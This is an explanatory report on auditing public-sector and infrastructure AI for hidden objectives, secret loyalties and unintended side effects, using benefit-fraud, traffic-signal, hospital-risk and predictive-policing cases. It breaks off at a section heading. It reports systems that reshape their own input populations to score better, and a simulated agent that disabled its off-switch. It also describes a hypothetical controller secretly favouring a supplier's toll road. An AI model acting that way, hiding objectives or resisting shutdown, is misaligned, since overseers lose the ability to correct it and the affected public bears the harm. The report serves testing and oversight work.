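# Testing civic and critical-infrastructure AI for hidden objectives and unintended side effects

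## What is being tested, and for what?

Public bodies and utilities use artificial intelligence (AI) to score benefit claims, time traffic signals, balance power grids and check maintenance paperwork. An ordinary acceptance test checks whether such a system does its job, such as finding fraud or shortening traffic queues. A system can pass that test and still pursue an objective its operators do not know about, or make life worse for people its designers never considered. Those people are part of the affected population, which means everyone whose situation the system changes, including people who never use it, such as a pedestrian whose wait at the kerb depends on a traffic-control computer's timings.

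### Three kinds of system

Some of these systems score people. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), Britain's benefits ministry, runs a model on requests for advances of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. An advance is a repayable sum that supports a claimant until the first regular payment. DWP paid out 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. The model's public transparency record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes a classifier trained on the outcomes of past advances. It uses the characteristics of a new claim to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who decides whether to pay without seeing the score or knowing that the model picked the case.

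Other systems are operational technology, the engineering term for hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, include traffic automation in this category, alongside dams and wastewater treatment, because these systems can injure people. In Pittsburgh's Surtrac system, cameras detect approaching vehicles, software groups them into "platoons", and a computer at each junction recalculates its signal timings every second and sends its predictions to neighbouring junctions. Popular Science's *The future of open city streets could start with smarter traffic lights* (spring 2022) reports that travel time fell by 26% and idling at red lights by 40% after the first nine junctions got the system in 2012. Other signal software, such as Green Light, which Google (2025) counted in 18 cities, only recommends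 timings, and city engineers choose whether to apply them.

Language-model agents are newer. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply. An agent is software that uses such a model, or another kind, to make decisions and start actions on its own. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, has tried agents on requests to take power lines and generators out of service for maintenance. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, described a prototype that flags anomalies in a request and suggests the next step, while human operators make the final decision. Khuhro has since claimed, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, that the agents are in production and process more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. Khuhro is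 a senior vice-president of the company that sells the product, so the claim calls for some caution.

Limiting AI to an advisory role is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology. They also warn that operators who rely on AI can miss whatever the AI misses. A reviewer who starts the day with 500 requests already checked by AI will probably look hardest at the ones it flagged.

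### Stated objective, proxy and behaviour

It helps to distinguish three things about any of these systems. The stated objective is what the operator publicly says the system is for. The proxy is the measurable quantity the system is built to raise or lower in place of that objective. The behaviour is what the system does once it runs.

DWP's stated objective is to prevent fraud without burdening honest claimants. Databases record how earlier requests turned out, not whether they were actually fraudulent. The fairness assessment in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) counts a referral as correct if the employee then refuses payment. The model is therefore scored as right when the employee wrongly refuses an honest claimant, and as wrong when a referred claimant is a fraudster but the employee pays them.

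DWP compared claimants in each age group with those aged 35 to 44, and non-UK nationals with UK nationals, for the year to March 2025. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups compared.

| Group | Likelihood of referral by the model | Likelihood that a referral ends in refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
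| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

For the younger groups, both ratios are above 1, which DWP takes as a sign that the model is responding to real risk. The model refers people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often, but those referrals are accurate only a little more than half as often. It refers non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, and those referrals are about as accurate as anyone's. If they are no more accurate, the share of non-UK nationals' requests that the model refers and an employee then pays anyway is also at least 2.27 times as high. The median delay for such a request was one day. DWP concluded that the model was not working as well as it expected and said it would retrain it, but judged the concern about discrimination to be minimal.

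In Pittsburgh, the proxy left out pedestrians' waiting time because Surtrac's cameras pointed at vehicles. Popular Science reported that pedestrians and cyclists noticed longer waits at corners while cars idled less, but it gave no measurement of the difference. The official summary, USDOT's *Surtrac for the People* (2018), credits the pilot with 40% less vehicle waiting and 20% lower emissions, and also gives no figure for pedestrians. Carnegie Mellon University's *Surtrac 2.0* describes a later upgrade meant to coordinate traffic signals with walk signals and give pedestrians much more crossing time. The engineers had chosen what to measure and could revisit that choice.

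A language-model agent's proxy is harder to identify. The model's developer trained it against the developer's own measures, and the utility then steers it with written instructions, operating procedures and past cases. No single line of code defines the quantity the agent optimises, so a tester has to infer much of it from behaviour.

### Hidden objectives and side effects

A side effect is a change the system causes in something its objective does not include. The longer waits in Pittsburgh are one example. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes a hypothetical one, in which an AI system might well divert energy away from older, less efficient homes if that improved the grid's performance.

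A hidden objective is an outcome that an AI system systematically favours and that nobody has disclosed to the people who approve or oversee the system. The term applies whether a supplier wrote the objective into the software, an intruder inserted it, or training produced it without anyone intending it. A hidden objective that favours a particular person or organisation is called a secret loyalty.

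Side effects often occur without a hidden objective, and the nationality figures are probably an example. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens living in Britain, accepted in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in DWP's model. It did so after visiting the site and seeing classified material, so outsiders cannot check the finding. If it is right, the 2.27 most likely arises because the model responds to other features of a claim that are more common among non-UK nationals.

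A system can also have a hidden objective before it causes any side effect. None of the published accounts above reports a hidden objective, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose a supplier's signal software turns the lights green for one delivery firm's vans, but the firm has not yet opened in the city. The software has a secret loyalty, but it won't change anyone's wait until the vans arrive, so there is no side effect to measure yet.

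Withholding details of a model from the public does not amount to a hidden objective, so long as the people who approve and oversee the model know what it favours. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, counted 17 fields that DWP had redacted from its transparency record on the ground that the details would help fraudsters. Whether or not the redactions are justified, they leave everyone else relying on the overseers' word about what the model favours.

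### Benign and harmful optimisation

Optimisation means adjusting decisions to raise or lower the proxy. It nearly always leaves somebody worse off, since giving one street a green light means stopping traffic on another. Optimisation is therefore not harmful merely because somebody loses.

Optimisation can be provisionally defined as benign if its negative effects are disclosed, accepted by those entitled to accept them, and no larger than the goal requires, and as harmful otherwise.

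Each part of this is contestable, as DWP's model shows. DWP published its assessment in July 2025, about four years after the model went into use, so it is debatable whether this counts as disclosure or late disclosure. DWP itself found the burdens on claimants "reasonable and proportionate". A ministry answerable to Parliament is arguably entitled to accept those burdens on claimants' behalf, though DWP was arguably also judging its own work. On size, Trendall reports DWP's admission that the model directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told him that this "raises questions about the proportionality" of the tool. DWP replies that the model is about three times as good at finding fraud as a random sample.

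Much of this disagreement is about which baseline to compare the system's effects with. DWP used to require every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. Compared with that policy, the model spares most people a good deal of trouble. Compared with dropping the model and keeping DWP's other fraud controls, it adds checks, and adds them unevenly. Both comparisons are legitimate, but an assessment is incomplete unless it names its baseline.

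Testing can sometimes show whether a side effect is larger than the goal requires. TfL, London's transport authority, tried signals that gave pedestrians an average of 56 extra minutes of green time a day at each site. The largest increase in journey time was 9 seconds for buses and 11 seconds for general traffic. At those crossings, some of the pedestrians' earlier waiting had saved drivers almost no time, though other junctions may well be different.

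A deeper objection, which better data would not remove, is that the definition is largely about procedure. A heavy burden that a council lawfully imposes on a minority who object to it would pass, while a trivial one that somebody forgot to write down would fail. A reader who thinks fairness matters more than authorisation will want to add a condition about who bears the burden.

### Testing from outside, from inside, and after launch

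In a black-box test, the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. The tester submits cases, or collects real ones, and compares the outputs. DWP's table of ratios is a black-box result, since one could compute it without knowing how the model works. In a white-box test, the tester also inspects the code, the weights (the numbers that training sets) and the activations (the numbers that a particular input produces inside the model).

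Examining a model's internals and examining its outputs can give different answers without either being wrong. On the published evidence, nationality is not a risk factor in DWP's model, but non-UK nationals are referred more often. An auditor who examined only the internals would have missed this disparity, and one who examined only the outputs might have accused DWP of making nationality a risk factor. Access to the internals does not guarantee understanding either, because a tester can have every weight of a large model and still be unable to explain what the weights do together.

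A system that passes either sort of test before launch still needs checking afterwards, because both the system and its surroundings change. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn of model drift, in which a model loses accuracy as it receives data unlike its training data. Operators also change systems on purpose. Once DWP retrains its model, the 2024–25 ratios describe only the earlier version, and DWP has already sent Parliament a newer effectiveness assessment with its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). Language models can also give different answers to the same request at different times, because their makers usually build in some randomness. Later checks therefore depend on good records, which are often missing. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), one expert says most utilities could not reconstruct what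 an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Official guidance is still being developed. The critical-infrastructure profile for America's standards institute, announced in *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), was only a concept note in April.

### An invented example: the traffic-signal controller

Suppose a city buys a controller for its 400 junctions. The city, the supplier and all the figures are invented. The stated objective is to cut congestion. The proxy is average vehicle delay, which is the total time vehicles lose at junctions divided by the number of vehicles. This average treats a full bus as one vehicle and excludes pedestrians.

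The controller cuts average vehicle delay by 12%, but pedestrians in the eastern district now wait longer to cross, and more cars use a toll road owned by an affiliate of the supplier. The longer waits and the extra toll-road traffic could each be an accepted trade-off, a side effect or the result of a hidden objective.

More than one label can apply to the same effect. The pedestrians' extra waiting is a side effect because the proxy has no term for it. It is also an accepted cost only if the council saw a forecast of those waits and approved them; a vote for "less congestion" is not enough. Even then, it might not be benign. If the controller could have achieved nearly the same 12% while leaving the eastern crossings alone, pedestrians are waiting longer than the goal requires.

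The toll road looks worse, but it could have an innocent explanation. If the roads leading to it have spare capacity, sending cars that way lowers average delay, and a controller with no information about who owns the road would do so. The tolls that drivers pay would then be another side effect. Alternatively, the supplier may have given toll-road traffic extra weight in the software, or the controller may have picked up the preference from the supplier's training data. If nobody told the council, either of these would be a hidden objective, and specifically a secret loyalty. The affiliate's profit is a reason to investigate, but it would be the same under either explanation. So would the 12%, the figure the city is most likely to publish. A record of what the controller does on a day when the toll road is closed might help to tell the explanations apart.

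## How does optimisation harm people nobody meant to harm?

The invented traffic-control supplier's controller lengthened waits in the city's eastern district, although nobody at the supplier had asked for that. Such harm can arise in at least five ways. The proxy may measure the wrong thing. The objective may leave out a harmful effect. The system's decisions may feed back into its own data, people may change their behaviour in response to it, or it may change who is in the population its operators use to measure its performance. Several of these often happen at once, but they are worth separating because a test that catches one can easily miss another.

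### A proxy that measures the wrong thing

The best-documented case comes from American health care. Health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra nursing attention and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to score patients and decide who should get a place. Such software scores about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used commercial product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Unusually for outside researchers, they had the product's inputs, outputs and objective, as well as the patients' later health records.

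The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically marked patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. If they scored above the 55th, it asked their doctors to consider the programme for them.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses depends on how often somebody sees a doctor, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and vital signs. Black patients had worse results for blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure, cholesterol and anaemia. To estimate how the gap affected who got places, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of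 the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software predicted each patient's medical spending in the following year without using race, and the hospital treated that prediction as a measure of need. This seemed reasonable because sicker people generally cost more. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because they had poorer access to care and received worse treatment when they sought it. The hospital therefore underestimated Black patients' needs relative to White patients', even when the software predicted spending accurately.

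The predictions were accurate. In the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor who checked the scores against costs, the outcome the developer had chosen, would have found very little wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the label, the outcome that a model learns to predict. "Avoidable cost" means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

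| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Any of the three labels would have been defensible, but the Black share of the top group is nearly twice as high with the last label as with the first.

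The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Replacing the cost label with a combined index of health and cost cut that difference by 84%, to 7,758, with no change to the training method. Human review had done much less to correct the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

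DWP's fraud model also learns from a stand-in for fraud. The equivalent check would be to establish independently whether each claim in a sample was fraudulent, then compare the findings with the model's scores.

### A cost left out of the objective

A designer can also measure the right thing and forget about something else. Vehicle delay is a perfectly good measure of vehicle delay.

Suppose 1,000 vehicles and 200 pedestrians an hour pass through one eastern junction in the invented city, and making each pedestrian wait 20 seconds longer would save each vehicle one second. Pedestrians would lose a total of 4,000 seconds an hour, while people in vehicles would gain only 1,500, assuming an average of 1.5 people per vehicle. But the proxy gives pedestrians' time a weight of zero, so the change counts as an improvement, and it would even if the extra wait were five minutes.

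So an optimiser will tend to increase a harm that its proxy omits, rather than just neglect it, wherever a little more of that harm improves its score on the proxy. The increase continues until some other rule stops it, such as a legal maximum on how long a pedestrian light can stay red. The longer waits in Pittsburgh may have arisen this way.

Once somebody notices the missing term, adding it is often easy, but choosing its weight is harder because engineers have no special authority on how many seconds of a driver's time equal one second of a pedestrian's.

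### Choosing the best of 1,000

Suppose the supplier generates 1,000 candidate timing policies, scores each one in a simulator and keeps the winner. If the scores follow a bell curve, the winner will on average score about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. (A standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average.)

Now suppose that half the variance in the scores comes from real differences in quality, and half from noise. Write the score as $S = Q + N$, where $Q$ is the part due to quality and $N$ is the noise, and measure both from their averages. If $Q$ and $N$ are independent and bell-shaped, the expected quality of a policy with score $s$ is

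$$E[Q \mid S = s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(N)}\; s = 0.5 \times 3.24 \approx 1.6$$

Only half the apparent gain is real, though the supplier could report all of it in good faith. If the city's 12% were a simulator result chosen this way, and the old timings were about as good as the average candidate, the city should expect about 6% on the street.

If the winning policy's extra 1.6 came from luck, running it again with fresh random traffic will expose this, because the score will drop to about 1.6. But $N$ contains everything that raises the score without raising quality, including delay that the policy shifts onto people whom the simulator does not count. If the extra 1.6 came from shifted delay, every rerun will give 3.2 again. Finding this error requires a different measure of success, just as the hospital's skewed scores came to light only when the researchers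 compared them with health.

A longer search increases both the real improvement and the error in the top score. The best of ten candidates scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. On these assumptions, half of that margin is still real. If the simulator occasionally makes enormous errors, most candidates at the top of a long list will be there because of those errors.

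### Feedback loops

Predictive-policing software learns from records of past crime, which partly reflect where officers were looking. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) studied the effects of this in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without relying on police records, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as frequent in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

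Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor, on Oakland's drug-crime records to make a prediction for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. In a further simulation, they assumed that officers discover 20% more crime wherever the software sends them, and they added the extra crimes to the data for later days. The gap in predicted crime rates between the targeted areas and the rest kept growing. The algorithm also doesn't account for harm to the people living in those areas. Lum and Isaac cite research linking heavy police scrutiny to worse mental and physical health.

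The health survey may be a poor guide to local drug use. But HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the research group where Lum worked, points out that the feedback loop does not depend on the survey. Even if the first day's data were representative, targeted patrols that found extra crime would make the later data unrepresentative.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the loop to a model simple enough to solve. An urn holds red balls for district A and black balls for district B. Each day the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the matching district and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. They never add a ball for a district the officer did not visit that day.

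If the two districts have equal crime rates, the long-run share of patrols each receives is a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. The split therefore depends on old records and early luck, and the police never learn that the districts are alike. If an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the share of patrols going to B approaches 100%, whereas a split proportional to those rates would give B about 52%.

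That last result is a little less alarming than it looks, because it describes the limit after infinitely many days. In this simplest urn, the ratio of A's balls to B's shrinks only as fast as roughly the eleventh root of the number of balls grows. A department that began with a large, evenly split urn would need about a hundred billion times as many records before A's count fell to a tenth of B's. Larger differences between areas, and models that discard old records, are more of a practical worry. Ensign and colleagues used Oakland's figures to simulate the city's two areas with the most recorded incidents, giving each ball a 1% chance of deletion after every round. Within 1,000 days the model was sending practically every patrol to the busier area, whereas a proportional split would have sent 56.7% there.

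Their remedy is to discard a share of the crimes police discover in each area, equal to the share of days they go there. If officers go to A on 90% of days and B on 10%, the department drops 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. The remaining crimes reflect the true ratio between the two areas. The department can do this without access to the software's internals, because the filter acts only on the inputs. Including crimes that residents report weakens the feedback loop but does not remove it. The proof assumes that officers and residents record crime in proportion to its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence against that assumption.

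These are simulations, and The Markup (2021) points out that the Oakland study did not use any predictions that PredPol had made for a police force. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, ran a randomised trial instead. They found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between patrols that the software planned and those that human analysts planned. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to develop PredPol's algorithm. More importantly, analysts work from much the same records as the software, so the trial could not show whether both methods skewed arrests equally.

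The same loop could arise wherever a system determines what its operators see, for example if a water company inspects only the pipes its model flags. The simplest protection is to check some cases at random, regardless of their score. This is partly why DWP's comparison of its model with a random sample is valuable.

### People who adapt

In this kind of feedback loop, the crime rate can stay the same while the records change. Predictions can also change what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. A bank that expects an applicant to default will charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Drivers who see a congestion forecast take another road.

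Ordinary machine learning looks for parameters $\theta$ that give a low error on data from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the data that appear once people start acting on the model with those parameters. The quantity of interest becomes the performative risk,

$$PR(\theta) = E_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,[\ell(Z;\theta)]$$

where $Z$ is a case and $\ell$ is the error on it. Operators usually cope with shifting data by retraining the model every so often. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it has itself produced returns the same parameters. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is well behaved and the data do not respond too strongly to changes in the parameters. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends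 convergence to a broad class of algorithms that update continually, and names traffic prediction as a place where models learn from data that earlier models influenced.

A model can be stable, in the sense that retraining no longer changes its predictions, and still do a good deal of harm. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a biased coin, and their example can be adapted to borrowers. Suppose a bank scores borrowers by their predicted chance of default, and there are two equally common kinds of borrower. When everyone is scored at 50%, the riskier kind default 70% of the time and the safer kind 30%. Suppose also that for every 10 points a borrower's score moves above or below 50%, their actual chance of default moves 2 points in the same direction. A model trained on the old data scores the riskier borrowers at 70%, and 74% of them default. The bank retrains it and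 scores them at 74%, and 74.8% default. The process settles when their score and default rate are both 75%.

The model is now exactly right, and five in every hundred of the riskier borrowers default because of it. An accuracy check would not reveal this harm. The overall default rate would not reveal it either, because the safer borrowers' default rate has fallen from 30% to 25%. Testers can detect the harm only by comparing each group's default rate with its rate before the bank began to distinguish between borrowers.

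People can also deliberately change their details to get a better score, which Perdomo and colleagues treat as a special case. DWP worries that fraudsters would use a fuller transparency record to do this. If fraudsters do learn which answers avoid a check, a larger share of the checks will fall on honest claimants, who had no reason to change their answers.

In the invented city, drivers will notice that the eastern roads are faster and start using them. Some of the measured saving will disappear, and people who live along those roads will get traffic that a test on last year's journeys could not have shown. Methods for stabilising such a system also need checking. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of these methods, warns that some may increase bias and describes variants that add protection for under-represented groups.

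### A system that changes its own population

In the borrower example, the bank's average error is lowest at a score of about 83%, not at the stable score of 75%. The higher score raises the default rate to about 77%. It is further from the true rate than the stable score is, but it makes defaults more certain, and more certain outcomes are easier to predict. A system that improved its own accuracy by every available means would therefore cause more defaults.

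*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this possibility. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. The paper's main example is a news recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks. It can improve by learning what its readers like, or by driving away those who are hard to predict. The invented controller could do something similar. Average vehicle delay includes only the vehicles still on the road, so it falls if people with slow, awkward journeys give up driving.

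Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that merely exists and one that training can pick up. Driving readers away may raise the measured score, but the algorithm may never learn to do it if it is trained only on immediate results. They call such an incentive "hidden", in a different sense from the hidden objectives that auditors look for. It stops being hidden when a change in the training method lets later consequences influence what the algorithm learns.

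They built very simple tests to detect this. In one, the algorithm predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction, without trying to influence the outcome, is zero for each. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other perfectly predictable at the next step. An algorithm fails the test to the extent that it accepts a larger error now to make a later prediction easier.

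Systems trained in the ordinary way passed the test, but adding population-based training, a common tuning method, often made them fail. This method trains many copies in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the better ones. Much like choosing the best of 1,000 policies, this favours copies that have made their own future easier. In a simulated news service, adding the same method produced earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests, even though the objective was the same with or without it.

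Moving the copies between separate environments, so that none benefits from its own earlier influence, fixed the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the simulated news service. These were all toy settings, and Krueger and colleagues deliberately built the possibility of a shift into them. Even so, the results show that a system's objective alone is not enough to predict its behaviour. A city whose supplier changes its tuning method should probably repeat its tests, even if the objective stays the same.

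### Accurate rankings when there is little to share

A system can avoid all of these problems and still widen inequality. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two rules for rationing a public service. A hierarchical rule serves everyone in the top category before moving to the next, while a weighted rule gives each category a fixed share of places. In the illustration below, 100 people have high need, 100 have moderate need, and the weighted rule reserves 60% of places for people with high need.

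| Places | Hierarchical: high need | Hierarchical: moderate need | Weighted: high need | Weighted: moderate need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100% | 50% | 90% | 60% |
| 110 | 100% | 10% | 66% | 44% |
| 50 | 50% | 0% | 30% | 20% |

As places run out, the weighted rule keeps the ratio between the two groups' chances at 1.5. Under the hierarchical rule, the ratio rises from 2 to 10, and then moderate-need people have no chance. If most members of a minority are in the moderate category, they will be the first to lose places under the hierarchical rule when the budget is cut, even though the rule treats everyone within a category alike.

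Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, add accuracy to this. They use the same kind of signal-plus-noise score as the selection calculation. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between two groups' average true risk, $\rho$ the accuracy of the ranking on a scale from 0 to 1, and $t$ the score needed for a place. When places are very scarce, the ratio $D$ of the groups' chances grows roughly as

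$$D \propto \exp(t \cdot \rho \cdot \Delta)$$

Scarcity and accuracy multiply each other's effect on the gap between groups. In the simulated population, with places for 5% of people and a perfectly accurate ranking, 7.4% of the higher-risk group and 2.6% of the other group got a place. With accuracy lowered to 0.2, the shares were about 5.5% and 4.5%, because ranking errors made the allocation partly random.

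This is not obviously bad. An accurate ranking sends more help to the group at higher risk, which is usually why an agency wanted a ranking. Moon and colleagues also tested American breast-cancer records, in which Black patients had the higher predicted risk of death. With places for 5% of patients, the ranking would choose 8.8% of Black patients and 4.5% of White patients, and many people would think that right for a scarce treatment. In a fraud investigation, the same ratio would burden the higher-scoring group, including its honest members. Moon and colleagues note that their result does not depend on whether the thing rationed is a benefit or a burden. They also varied accuracy by adding noise to finished scores, so their data show the effect of making a ranking less accurate, not of building a better model.

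The result matters more when the software uses a wrong proxy. The more precisely a hospital's software ranks patients by future cost, the more reliably it will pass over people who are ill but whose care is expected to cost little. Moon and colleagues suggest that agencies report the ratio across a range of budgets and accuracy levels. Where the ratio climbs steeply, an agency could group people with similar scores and choose among them by lottery. This would make the agency somewhat less able to find the neediest people, so the choice is one for policymakers.

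### Measuring side effects nobody has listed

A tester can compare waits, arrests or chronic conditions once somebody has thought to check them. But Krueger and colleagues consider it intractable to put a value on every possible strategy and side effect in a real setting. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, have tried to avoid listing side effects by penalising impact in general.

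Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise the loss of options. Let $s_t$ be the actual state of the world at time $t$, and $s'_t$ the state in the baseline. $R(x;s)$ measures how easily the system could get from state $x$ to state $s$, from 0 for impossible to 1 for already there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states in the set $\mathcal{S}$:

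$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

Training then maximises the ordinary reward minus a multiple of $d$. Breaking a vase brings a large penalty because it makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, while moving the vase to another table brings only a small one.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, penalise changes in what the system could achieve. They choose a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the system could do at goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing:

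$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\mathrm{Scale}(s)} \sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

$R$ is now the task's ordinary reward, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\mathrm{Scale}(s)$ puts it in comparable units. The absolute value makes gains in ability count as well as losses, so the penalty also discourages a system from acquiring power it does not need.

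Both methods need a baseline to compare the world with, and the choice of baseline affects what the software does. Using the world's starting state as the baseline penalises every change, whoever caused it. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' small simulated worlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner, and software trained with this baseline takes the dish off the belt. An inaction baseline compares the world with what would have happened if the system had never acted. This creates another problem, called offsetting. Software that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt will collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase breaks in the baseline. A stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the software no longer has an incentive to put it back.

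Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline avoided all of these failures in the small worlds. Turner and colleagues got similar results on their own set, where a version that penalised only losses disabled its off-switch and the full version did not. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later used a larger game and found that a single random auxiliary goal was enough to prevent many side effects, with a modest drop in performance.

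Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation are much harder to apply to a city, and not only because a city is bigger. A long wait at the kerb doesn't make any future state of the city unreachable, since an engineer could retime the lights tomorrow, so relative reachability would score the pedestrians' lost time at roughly zero. Attainable utility preservation would register it only if one of the auxiliary goals depended on walking, which would mean somebody had more or less specified that harm already. A signal controller also has no equivalent of doing nothing, because leaving every light as it is would hold much of the traffic at red. The engineer has to choose a substitute, such as the old fixed timings, and then predict how thousands of drivers would have responded to it. Both penalties also add up changes without recording who bears them.

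The baselines are still useful to a tester because each corresponds to a comparison a city might make. A simple before-and-after study uses the starting state as its baseline, so it would count traffic from a new housing estate as an effect of the controller. An estimate of how the city would have developed without the controller uses the inaction baseline. Switching the controller off for a week comes close to the stepwise inaction baseline, and it can miss damage that has built up. If a shop by an eastern crossing has already closed for lack of customers on foot, it will stay closed that week, and the comparison will show no difference.

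### Hazard analysis and asking people

One way safety engineers look for unlisted effects is to work through the system's actions one by one. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which Leveson and Thomas set out in their *STPA Handbook* (2018), analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and with which information. For each control action, they ask how it could be dangerous to omit it, to give it in the wrong circumstances, to give it too early, too late or out of order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Then they work out what could cause each case.

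For the invented controller's green pedestrian signal, "stops too soon" means that an elderly person is still halfway across the road when the traffic starts, and "too late" means that people lose patience and cross on red. Neither would appear in a report on average vehicle delay. The analysis needs no working system, so a city can do it before buying anything, and testers can use the results to decide what to record. It doesn't estimate how often these events will happen. Its coverage also depends on which losses the analysts listed at the start, and traffic engineers might well list collisions but not think of missed hospital appointments.

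People who cross a road would think of the harms that optimising its traffic could cause them. Kusner and Loftus (2020) argue in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* that developers should build predictive algorithms together with the people they are likely to affect, who know the context and history. Amsterdam consulted a council that included welfare recipients about Smart Check, its experimental model for choosing welfare applications to investigate. In Pittsburgh, pedestrians and cyclists noticed the longer waits. A city could hold such conversations before launching a system, add the effects people predict to its hazard analysis, and then measure them.

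Complaints are weaker evidence of how large a harm is, since the people who complain may not be those who lose most. Some people also don't know they are being harmed. A pedestrian notices a long wait, but a patient whom the hospital's software scored too low had no way of knowing that she was being passed over despite being sicker than the average patient with her score, and perhaps no way of knowing that the programme existed. Finding such patients took medical records and a comparison between groups.

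## Can behaviour alone reveal a hidden objective?

A comparison between groups can show that a system harms somebody without showing why. The invented city can count the extra cars on the toll road, but it cannot learn from the count whether anybody built the controller to fill that road. A tester has to infer the objective from the controller's actions, and the same actions often fit several objectives. The origin of the objective also matters, because it determines what other evidence is likely to exist.

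### Where a hidden objective comes from

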